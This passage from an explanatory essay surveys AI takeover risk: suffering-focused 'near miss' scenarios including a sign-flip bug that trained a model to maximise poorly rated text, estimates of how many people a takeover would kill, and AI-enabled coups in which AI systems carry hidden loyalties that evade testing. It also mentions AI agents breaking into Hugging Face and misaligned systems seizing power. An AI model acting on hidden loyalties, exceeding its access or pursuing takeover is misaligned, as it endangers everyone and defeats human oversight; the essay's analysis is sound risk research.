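| Maximise their satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study the world, but help only by giving information | They can warn of predators, but can't explain infectious disease to ants |
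| Use their knowledge, but act only in ways ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal |
| Protect the ants without changing the ant hill | They settle the galaxy to keep the ants safe, but the ants can never leave Earth |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood everything | A council of humans argues about what that would be |

Several of these are proposals that alignment researchers make for AI, such as systems that only answer questions or that try to infer what people want. Each one avoids some disasters and gives up some benefits. The last allows the most benefits, but there may be no fact about what ants would want from modern physics, since an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant. The council might instead just maximise the ants' pleasure, but then it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

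The comparison may exaggerate the problem. People, unlike ants, could ask a superintelligence to explain its plans and reject those they didn't understand. Conitzer considers whether humans could follow such explanations with enough help, but doubts that we could understand everything important. His example is quantum physics, which people still have little intuitive grasp of after a century. Yet engineers use it to design computer chips, so people can make good decisions about things they don't grasp intuitively. The harder cases are plans, like the anteater farms, whose harmful effects we couldn't recognise even after an explanation.

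Conitzer doesn't think the problem is hopeless, and he accepts that current alignment methods may work well for less extreme systems. But he suggests that aligning a true superintelligence really well could require answers to all the main problems of philosophy, including whether there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, and people could feel safer leaving decisions to it. But Conitzer asks whether we would accept its answer if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

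## The view that mass suffering would be worse than extinction

MacAskill and Trammell's scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, but a future could also score below 0. For example, a galaxy that an AI had filled with minds in constant pain would be worse than an empty one.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, formerly the Foundational Research Institute, has worked on this possibility for about a decade. *Suffering focused AI safety*, which it published in 2016, argues that people who focus on suffering should worry less about extinction than about what a powerful, badly aligned AI might do. Tobias Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* argues that preventing such futures should be a top priority.

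### A moral claim and an empirical one

A future can contain an enormous amount of suffering and still be better than nothing. In a civilisation of a trillion people, 990 billion might be very happy while ten billion live in agony. That is more people in agony than are alive today, but many of us would still prefer this civilisation to an empty universe. Someone who prefers the empty universe probably believes that suffering weighs more than happiness, which is a moral claim. Whether such futures are likely enough to matter is an empirical question.

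The moral claim has stronger and weaker versions. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni describes views on which suffering counts for some multiple of an equal amount of happiness, and stricter views on which no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Others hold only that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral.

Supporters of the stricter views can point to a problem with adding up happiness and suffering. Doing so implies that a world where everyone flourishes is worse than one where billions of people are tortured, as long as the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the "very repugnant conclusion". Giving suffering ten times the weight doesn't avoid it, because ten times as many barely happy people would outweigh the suffering again.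 Counting only suffering does avoid it, but implies that painless extinction is better than a paradise where one person stubs a toe. A view that gives absolute priority only to extreme suffering avoids both results, though its supporters have to say where extreme suffering begins.

Someone can reject all of these views and still think that some futures are worse than extinction. A future in which nearly everyone was in agony would score below 0 even if suffering and happiness counted equally. DiGiovanni adds that people who are unsure which moral view is right have a reason to prevent severe suffering, since it is bad under most views, while what is good differs between them.

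The Center's own publications differ on how likely such outcomes are. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) consider them about as likely as extinction. DiGiovanni thinks the worst of them are much less likely. Soares gives strong dystopia a probability near zero. There are no past cases to count, so the estimates depend on how plausible the proposed causes are.

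### Cruelty, threats and by-products

Apart from sadistic rulers, few people want others to suffer for no reason, but many think wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when punishment deters nobody. A ruler with advanced technology could act on that belief for as long as the regime lasted. Training might also produce vengeful AI systems if being ready to retaliate helped them compete.

Threats between powerful AI systems could cause suffering that none of them wants. Suppose one AI cares about people and a rival wants only territory. The rival threatens to create billions of minds in pain unless the caring AI gives up a star system. If the caring AI has a policy of never giving in, the rival may carry out the threat so that others will believe its next threat. A deal would have been better for both, but that is also true of most human wars, which happen anyway. This danger requires at least two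 systems of comparable power, and it would largely disappear if a single AI took over everything within reach.

Suffering could also be a by-product of large-scale computation. DiGiovanni suggests that an interstellar civilisation might use vast numbers of digital minds as workers, or simulate the evolution of life in such detail that the simulated animals could feel pain. This could happen even if the people or AI systems in charge weren't cruel. Farmers don't set out to make animals suffer, but by 2020 people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, many of them raised on factory farms.

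This seems the most likely of the three, because indifference is far more common than cruelty and cheap labour is useful for almost any aim. It depends on whether digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute, and on how hard it is to build useful ones that don't suffer. If that is easy, even slight concern for them would prevent most of the harm. Even an aligned AI might lack that concern. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning AI with society's present values could lock in the flaws in those values.

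### Near misses

In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that an AI with nearly the right aims could be far worse than one that doesn't care about people at all. He calls this a "near miss".

His simplest example is a system that contains a perfect description of what people value and an instruction to maximise it. A sign error makes the system minimise it instead. An AI built to maximise paperclips would have no reason to torture anyone, but this one would use its description of human values to fill the galaxies with what people find unbearable.

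Something similar has happened on a small scale. DiGiovanni describes a case in which OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug caused the model to learn to produce as much of that text as possible. A complete reversal like this is easy to notice while a system is weak, and Tomasik hopes that his sign-flip example is unrealistic.

In his other example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates huge numbers of minds with something like severe depression. Each mind would suffer much less than after a sign flip, because the AI isn't aiming at suffering. The mistake would be much harder to catch, since nobody could easily check whether an unfamiliar kind of mind was happy.

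Partial alignment is therefore not necessarily better than none. The table gives an invented example in which an indifferent AI is worth 0 and an aligned one is worth 1.

| Alignment effort | Indifferent AI | Near miss | Aligned AI | Expected value if a near miss is worth −1 | Expected value if a near miss is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.10 | −0.30 |
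| High | 10% | 4% | 86% | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The risk of narrowly missing human values peaks somewhere between making no alignment effort and having perfect methods. With no effort, developers aren't aiming at human values at all, and with perfect methods they don't miss. Whether more alignment research makes a near miss more or less likely therefore depends on which side of the peak we are on. Developers already train their systems to care about what people want, so making no effort isn't a realistic option. If they are past the peak, or could get past it quickly, the possibility of near misses is a reason to do more alignment research.

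Tomasik also points out that near misses are only one source of suffering. An AI maximizing paperclips might simulate people in agony because the calculation was useful, whereas one with roughly human values might at least avoid torture. He has no firm opinion on which kind of AI would cause more suffering overall. He thinks research on avoiding near misses is probably more useful than either increasing or reducing standard alignment work.

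Threats create a similar problem. Someone could pressure an AI that cares about people by threatening to hurt them, which wouldn't work on an indifferent AI. DiGiovanni favours research on how AI systems can cooperate and avoid destructive conflicts, which gets much less attention than alignment.

### When preventing extinction does good

Suppose that if humanity survives, the future is good (worth 1) with probability *p* and otherwise bad (worth −*k*). Extinction is worth 0. Preventing extinction then has positive expected value only if:

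*p* − (1 − *p*) × *k* > 0, or *k* < *p*/(1 − *p*)

If there is a 99% chance that the future is good, *k* has to be below 99, meaning that the bad future must be less than 99 times as bad as the good one is good.

This limit assumes that people should maximise expected value. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* describes a risk-weighted alternative that lets people give extra weight to worse outcomes. One simple version replaces *p* with *p*² in the formula. The table shows both limits.

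| Chance that a surviving future is good | Highest acceptable *k* | Highest acceptable *k* with extra weight on the worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.3 |
| 99% | 99 | 49 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 499 |

Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that people who care about the long-term future should use a risk-sensitive theory of this kind, and that under this theory they should sometimes hasten extinction. This result can equally be a reason to doubt one of the assumptions behind it.

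The value of *k* depends on both facts and moral weights. If the bad future has as much suffering as the good one has happiness, and the two count equally, *k* is 1, and preventing extinction is worthwhile whenever a good future is more likely than a bad one. If the bad future has ten times as much suffering, and each unit of suffering counts ten times as much as a unit of happiness, *k* is 100. Two people could therefore agree that there is a 99% chance of a good future and still disagree about whether preventing extinction does good.

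Good futures would have some suffering too. In the earlier example of a trillion people, 1% live in agony. If their agony is as intense as the others' happiness, that future is better than nothing only if suffering counts for less than 99 times as much as happiness. Someone who thinks that no happiness can outweigh agony would put it below 0, along with nearly every other future they could realistically hope for, so forecasts of how likely a good future is would hardly matter to them.

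### The case for preventing extinction

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, ask whether a future in which humanity's descendants settle space would be better than none. They first imagine today's world, with its people, farmed animals and wild animals, spread across other planets. In their model, this future has positive value if each creature is weighted by its number of neurons, but negative value if it is weighted by the square root of that number. A human has about 85 billion neurons. If an insect has 100,000, one person would count as much as 850,000 insects under the first weighting but only about 920 under the second. The second weighting therefore makes the suffering of small animals matter far more.

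Since the sign depends on a choice like this, their main argument is more general. Future people will be able to shape the world as they like. They might want for others what we would want after careful thought, or things we consider neutral, but they are much less likely to want exactly what we consider bad. We should therefore expect them to put far more effort into creating happiness than into creating suffering.

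This is a strong argument against expecting widespread deliberate cruelty, but a weaker one against expecting suffering as a by-product, because people can cause harm without wanting to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects could outweigh the good people intend. They hope that even a little concern for digital minds would greatly reduce the harm, and note that designed minds need not be as prone to intense pain as evolution may have made animals. DiGiovanni is less hopeful, because a great future may require many things to go right together, while a single fault could cause massive suffering.

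Our descendants could choose not to settle space if they learned that it would do more harm than good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option adds only a little value, because people wise enough to refrain would probably settle space fairly well anyway, while cruel or indifferent rulers wouldn't refrain. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* concludes that some resources should go to preventing the worst futures in advance, but it explicitly rejects the idea that anyone should increase the risk of extinction.

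### What would replace humanity

The break-even formula treats extinction as worth 0, but if humans died out, aliens or another species from Earth might settle space instead. Suppose that human settlement would be worth −1, that there is a 20% chance of someone else settling the same region, and that their future would be *x* times as bad. Preventing extinction is then better only if 0.2 × *x* is more than 1, so their future would have to be over five times as bad as ours. They would also probably arrive millions of years later and reach less of the universe, which raises the threshold further. The possibility of a worse replacement therefore gives people who expect human settlement to be bad some reason to prevent extinction, but perhaps not enough to change their minds.

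AI takeover is different because the AI itself could settle space after humanity is gone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably do this, and might run huge numbers of suffering minds for its own purposes. If it were certain to settle space, preventing the takeover would be an improvement even if the AI's future were only slightly worse than ours. They conclude that preventing extinction by AI is probably good even for someone who cares mainly about suffering.

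DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work is reliably good by this standard. People with an aligned AI might spread life through the universe without preventing the suffering in it, a cruel ruler could use the same system, and a small improvement in alignment might turn an indifferent AI into a near miss. These are reasons to be unsure which future would contain more suffering, but they don't show that the aligned one would.

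Brauner and Grosse-Holz call efforts to prevent extinction from causes other than AI "robustly positive" on many moral views. That is fair for people who weigh happiness and suffering about equally, since they would have to expect a very bad future before judging these efforts harmful. It is too strong for people who give suffering much more weight, because they can accept the same forecasts and conclude that the efforts are harmful. In the *Discussion Thread* (2025) for the Effective Altruism Forum's debate week, one participant took an intermediate position, calling the value of a surviving future positive "but not robustly" so.

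The Center for Reducing Suffering repeats a comparison of preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery where some prizes are terrible. People who disagree about whether to prevent extinction can still agree to prevent the worst outcomes. The Foundational Research Institute argued that this should also be easier than achieving the best outcome, because avoiding a few outcomes takes less precision than achieving a particular one. But that is true only if people can tell which designs and policies lead to the outcomes they want to avoid, and near misses are dangerous because they are hard to tell apart from success.

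## Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone

An AI system could take control of the world and leave people comfortable but powerless, or it could kill them all. When a survey question combines extinction and disempowerment, the answers don't show which one researchers expect. People who think a takeover is possible mostly disagree about how much an AI would gain from killing everyone, and how much it would have to care about people to let them live.

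### What an indifferent AI would do

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people would kill them because living things contain energy that it could use for something else. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning all the living things on a square metre of land gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there. Extra energy early on could help the AI send out spacecraft sooner and reach galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

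Soares argues that an AI could take the energy in the Earth's plants and animals as well as the Sun's, so the Sun's far greater supply would not necessarily lead it to leave the Earth alone. Surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would also freeze the Earth, so people would die even if the AI had no use for their bodies.

People might also be a threat to the AI, because anyone who has built one superintelligence could build another. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill people than to watch them so closely that they could never try. One reader disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

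Soares doesn't expect the AI to keep people for trade either. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and the remaining ones are kept because some people like horses. An AI that liked having people around would likewise spare them. But he thinks making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

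### How little it would cost to spare people

Christiano replied in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Delay would account for most of what an AI lost by sparing people. Industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill people as a side effect, and he guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay this growth by about a month. A billion years of expansion into space is 12 billion months, so losing one month at the start would make very little difference.

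Christiano sees no basis for confidence that an AI wouldn't care about us at all, because its preferences could be as messy as ours. He points out that humanity would spend far more than a trillionth of the world's income, about $100 a year, on things it cares about only slightly, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that most people don't believe in. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%.

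Yudkowsky answers in *The Sun is big* that an AI would need a reason to spare the Earth, even if doing so took very little of its resources. By leaving a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth, the AI would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he wouldn't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

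This is a good answer to people who think the Earth is safe because the solar system is big, but it doesn't answer Christiano, who expects the AI to have some slight wish to spare people. Billionaires do pay for things they care about. A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong essay, gave the example of Jeff Bezos, who had the Apollo 11 rocket's engines raised from the sea floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. The reader added that nobody else gets to choose what a billionaire's money buys.

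Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expects it to replace us with a version it prefers. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, which would change nature a great deal. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also warns that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice.

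An AI with a preference for human-like things could well be satisfied with replacements for existing people. But if it had even a slight wish to respect what those people want, replacing them would go against that wish. Nobody knows which kind of concern training is more likely to produce, or whether it would produce either.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, puts numbers on these arguments. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He also counts someone as dead if they are changed into a very different person without their informed consent. He counts humanity as extinct if a takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years.

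Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, at a cost of well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might care about them itself, or expect a reward from someone else who does, such as aliens it meets later. He also thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is then:

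0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

A slight motive to spare people could fail in several ways. An impatient AI might refuse to wait a month. Competing AI systems might be unable to slow down, because a lead of a few days could decide who gets most of the resources. Christiano considers such a conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An AI might also never get around to saving people, since even capable organisations tend to neglect tiny priorities unrelated to their main work.

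Greenblatt then allows for a 30% chance that the AI cares about people much more strongly, and for the possibility that it doesn't want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

People could also die in the takeover itself. Killing them might help an AI win or keep power, especially if it were too weak to be sure of winning otherwise. Failed attempts could kill many people too. Greenblatt notes that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of the population. Readers objected that coup leaders need people to rule and countries to trade with, while an AI might need neither. He replied that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI could build up its power gradually. That makes sense for an AI that can wait, but less so for one that expects people to discover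 its plans or a rival to strike first.

An AI might also want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, perhaps because its training data had so much to do with humans. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely. The table gives his estimates for each cause, assuming a takeover happens.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
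| The takeover itself | 25% of people die on average, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% |
| An aim of killing or changing people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |

If the three causes were independent, the chance that at least one of them caused extinction would be about 22%, close to the 25% Greenblatt gives. He guesses that an average of 35% of people would die in takeovers that don't cause extinction. The expected share of people killed is therefore:

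- Extinction: 25% × 100% = 25%.
- No extinction: 75% × 35% ≈ 26%.
- Total: about 51%, which he rounds to 50%.

With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 4.1 billion expected deaths.

The result depends heavily on the 85% chance of a slight motive. One reader of the notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. If the figure is 15% instead of 85%, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough falls from 68% to 12%, and most takeovers would probably kill nearly everyone. We can't determine from tests on present systems which figure is more accurate.

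Another reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought it would usually make no difference if an AI cared slightly about people. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. An AI could likewise prefer a world with people in it and still prefer an extra galaxy to saving them. If it could reach about four billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be four galaxies.

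Greenblatt answered that he means caring enough to give up that much. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But he accepted that an AI caring only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans alive.

He later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and gave a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction. If the 25% also refers only to industrial expansion, combining it with his other estimates gives a total chance of extinction of about 32%.

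### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, in a post on LessWrong, thinks a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or almost all of them. His forecast covers futures with and without a takeover:

- 63%: it kills fewer than 1% of people.
- 8%: it kills between 1% and 99%.
- 29%: it kills everyone, or keeps a tiny number alive in something like a zoo.

One of his reasons is that people would fight back desperately if they saw that the oceans were about to boil. Either they would stop the AI early, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also expects defences to work until they suddenly fail. For example, hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until there are too many patients to treat, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold.

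Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly work out how many galaxies it would give up by sparing people. He says that when today's systems defy humans, they have usually lapsed into an irrational or malicious persona.

He estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. One way to get this figure is to treat the 8% and 29% groups as the takeovers, and assume that half of humanity dies on average in the 8% group:

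(29 + 0.5 × 8) / (29 + 8) = 33/37 ≈ 89%

Calculating the estimate this way leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody, which Greenblatt considers possible. That would settle much of the disagreement by assumption.

The airliner comparison is weak, because everyone on board suffers the same crash, whereas people live all over the world. The Black Death's toll in Europe was also well within the range Levin considers unlikely. His argument about resistance is stronger, because an AI, unlike the plague, could deliberately kill the survivors. That argument applies best to an AI that people could still threaten. A far more capable one might be able to disarm them without killing them.

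### Survival without power

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AI development continues on its present course, people will probably survive but have only a tiny share of the universe. Farm animals suffer because people get something from them, but a superintelligence would gain nothing from using humans, so it would have no practical reason to make their lives bad. People could live very well within their share, but they would never have enough resources to become as powerful as the AI systems, and what they had would run out in the very distant future.

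An AI that took over would have to be at least slightly aligned to let people live without sharing power with them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares such an AI's attitude towards us to our attitude towards an imaginary civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which we probably wouldn't let die out if saving it took few resources and was completely safe. One reader called this outcome fragile, because an AI that cared slightly less would let people die, and one that cared slightly more would share power with them.

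In reply to another reader, the essay's author accepted that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Greenblatt considers other ways an AI could keep people alive using few resources. It might boil the oceans while people lived in shelters, or it might scan their brains and run the scans on computers. He counts such a copy as survival only if the person would accept it on reflection. Forecasters who expect the same events could therefore give different odds of extinction, depending on what they count as survival.

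In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looks for evidence in past events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. About half of all very large animal species died out after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight great ape species, and the other seven don't seem to have caused any extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also averages the extinction rate over all eight, which gives about 6%. Other comparisons include asteroids, past inventions, faulty products, and the share of the world's resources that governments and companies control.

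| Outcome by 2070 | Range of estimates | Averages |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.01% to 17% | 0.03% or 4% |
| Share of humanity's present resources that AI controls | 5% to 60% | 16% or 26% |

Each row has two averages because Freitas-Groff calculates them in two ways. For extinction, one average is more than a hundred times the other, so the comparisons are little help in estimating the exact risk. But both methods give a much higher figure for AI control than for extinction.

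We can't work out from these figures how likely people are to die if AI systems take over. The first row is a probability and the second is a share of resources, so dividing one by the other would be meaningless. AI systems could also control a large share of resources with people's consent. The animal extinctions do support part of Soares's argument, since humans wiped out many species without planning to. Freitas-Groff offers the numbers as a rough starting point, to adjust in light of other arguments.

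### Extinction without a takeover

AI could also help kill everyone without first seizing power. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes five ways that all or almost all humans could die.

In one scenario, nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all work and become most of the world's consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they have little money or political power, and most of them starve. This is a deadlier version of gradual disempowerment, in which each step is legal and many of the early ones seem like progress.

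The other four stories involve an intention to kill, though not always to kill everyone:

- Governments give their drones fixed rules for retaliation, and a border clash grows into a world war that human leaders can't stop.
- A robotics company at war with its own government releases a deadly disease and tries to bargain with the vaccine, but the bargaining fails.
- Terrorists practise killing everyone in a detailed simulation of the world until they have solved every problem with their plan.
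- AI systems win a war with the help of human allies and keep the survivors happy until machines can run the economy alone. Then they use the survivors as raw material.

The stories show that these futures are conceivable, but not how likely they are, and several depend on many things going wrong in a particular order. They also show that multiplying the chance of a takeover by the chance that it kills everyone would leave out some of the ways AI could cause extinction. The last story shows that people who survive a takeover may not stay safe, because the AI may spare them only while it needs them.

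### When the answer matters

Greenblatt thinks that whether an AI takeover would kill everyone should affect few decisions. If someone's estimate of the chance that a takeover would cause extinction rose from 10% to 90%, they probably shouldn't act differently, because people would lose nearly all of the future either way. Soares gives a similar reason for not having thought much about the question.

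They are right if the future could have filled billions of galaxies. People who kept a billionth of it would have lost 99.9999999%, and extinction would hardly add to the loss. (If the AI's own projects were valuable, less would be lost in both cases.)

Someone who doubts that humanity would ever have left Earth should disagree. In the earlier example of a million years on Earth, all 10^14 future people could still live under AI rule, though with much less freedom, while extinction would prevent all of those lives. By this measure, human survival could matter more than human control.

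Whether a takeover would kill everyone matters to anyone who cares how many people die, but it may not change their priorities. The table assumes a 10% chance of a takeover, chosen only for illustration.

| Average share of people a takeover would kill | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 89% (Levin) | 730 million |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 410 million |
| 10% | 82 million |
| 1% | 8 million |

A 10% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity also means 82 million expected deaths. Levin and Greenblatt would therefore both rank the takeover as worse, despite their disagreement. Someone who expected the takeover to kill less than a tenth of humanity would rank the other disaster as worse.

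Survival also affects how much risk people now alive should accept in return for the benefits of superintelligence. Under the most cautious assumptions in the earlier comparison, they should accept at most a 7% chance that a launch kills everyone. In that case, a successful launch is worth about 1.075 times as much to them as never launching. If a failed launch instead killed half of them and let the rest live out normal lives, the highest acceptable chance of failure, *x*, would be given by:

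(1 − *x*) × 1.075 + *x* × 0.5 = 1

This raises the limit to about 13%. The calculation assumes that survivors wouldn't mind losing control of their future, so the limit should be lower for anyone who would.

One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them that death is almost certain, if it isn't, would mislead them about what they care about most. Soares doubts that most people would keep those priorities on reflection. Even if he is right, people need accurate odds to reflect well.

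For someone who prioritizes preventing suffering, the number of deaths matters less than how the AI treats the survivors and any minds it creates. Greenblatt notes that if an AI used the survivors to make threats, the result could be worse than death.

Greenblatt notes that some measures could save lives even if they didn't stop a takeover in the long run. If many AI systems go rogue, some of the weaker ones might start a pandemic in a failed attempt to gain power. Faster vaccines and better screening of DNA orders could prevent some of those deaths.

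## Whether totalitarian control could become permanent

A person who used AI to take over the world might kill very few people in doing so. The harm would depend mainly on how long the regime lasted and what life was like under it. Advanced AI could make a dictatorship permanent by removing the things that ended earlier ones. Without that change, it would be reasonable to expect the dictatorship to end and humanity to recover, since Nazi Germany lasted about twelve years and the Soviet Union about seventy.

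The economist Bryan Caplan examined those endings in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008). He separates totalitarian governments, which try to remake human behaviour, from authoritarian ones, which let people live fairly normal lives. Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, though they needed only a small part of that brutality to stay in power. Authoritarian governments have often lasted much longer than totalitarian ones.

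### Why past dictatorships ended

Foreign armies ended Hitler's regime. He faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he would probably have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their regimes softened only under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping returned most Chinese farming to private hands after Mao died in 1976. Mikhail Gorbachev took over the Soviet Union in 1985 and began moderate reforms, but he lost control of them and the country dissolved in 1991.

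Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it, not because of hardship. Mao's position was secure while his Great Leap Forward starved 30 million people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

He thinks they lost faith largely because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea does, but it then misses new ideas and falls behind. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Rulers therefore have to choose between exposing their successors to foreign influence and becoming too weak to resist foreign armies. A world government wouldn't face this choice, because it would have no neighbours to envy or fear and could stagnate for centuries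 without falling behind anyone.

This account relies on very few cases, as Caplan admits, and there is evidence against giving succession so much weight. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) cites Anders Sandberg's calculation that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be true if most dictators lose power to rivals long before old age, while a few, like Stalin and Mao, remove every rival and are then stopped only by death. A ruler who wanted to stay in power forever would have to overcome both rivals and death.

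Dictators also depend on people who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days. The table lists the main causes and how AI might remove each.

| What ended or weakened a regime | Example | How AI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's death | Stalin, Mao | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI systems that go on pursuing a dead ruler's aims |
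| Officials who lost faith | Gorbachev's reforms | AI systems in place of officials |
| Soldiers who refused orders | Moscow, 1991 | Armed robots |
| Popular revolt | Romania, 1989 | Cheap surveillance, and AI workers who make strikes pointless |
| Foreign rivals | Germany, 1945 | A lead in weapons large enough to disarm every other country |

Surveillance is probably the least important of these changes, because the Soviet government after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan thinks the greater danger to such a regime is a secret sceptic who rises to the top of the ruling party. He expected future regimes to look for these sceptics with brain scans or genetic tests, but replacing the officials with AI would be simpler.

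### Replacing the people a ruler needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group, or even one person, could seize a country with AI systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Established democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots could make soldiers' loyalty irrelevant. The plotters might not need many robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

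A head of state could openly ask for obedient robots. For example, a government that feared war might rush to deploy robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the president, without settling what they should do when the two conflict. Even careful designers would find this hard to settle, because courts and presidents disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis, and a robot that refused every doubtful order would be a poor soldier.

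An AI company's chief executive could secretly prepare to seize power. Davidson and colleagues imagine a Dr Reeves, who runs a single national AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to make every later system secretly loyal to him as well, with each generation passing the loyalty to the next. The army tests its new drones and tanks but misses the hidden loyalty because nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect it. When the president threatens to escalate a foreign conflict, robots loyal to Reeves surround the White House.

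Both plots are much easier for someone with exclusive access to the best AI. As of April 2025, only three companies had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading projects. Automated research could also reduce the number of people inside each project who can use its best systems.

They also think a coup in the leading country could give its leaders control of the whole world. Caplan doubted this in 2008, because he thought other countries would learn of a breakthrough before its inventors could exploit it. The Knight Institute's 2026 essay partly supports him, since it says rivals can match the best AI systems within months. But if AI greatly speeds up research, a few months could bring progress that now takes decades. The leading country would need a monopoly only long enough to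 disarm everyone else, and could then prevent anyone from catching up.

A ruler who succeeded could replace even the allies who helped. Davidson and colleagues think this would make the ruler's hold on power unprecedentedly stable, because strikes, mutinies and resignations work by withdrawing labour that the ruler needs.

Such a ruler would depend completely on the AI systems instead. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that it is still difficult to make a large AI workforce loyal to anyone. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong pointed out that if the systems were misaligned, they could take power for themselves. That would end the dictatorship without restoring people's freedom.

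Davidson and colleagues believe that precautions could make the risk of a coup very low. They want independent experts to check AI systems for hidden loyalties, armies to buy from several suppliers, and no single person to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Anthropic's dispute with the US military over mass surveillance shows that a supplier can still try to limit what a government does with AI. But a government with its own systems wouldn't need the supplier's consent, so most of these precautions have to be in place before anyone attempts a coup.

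### Keeping a regime's aims fixed

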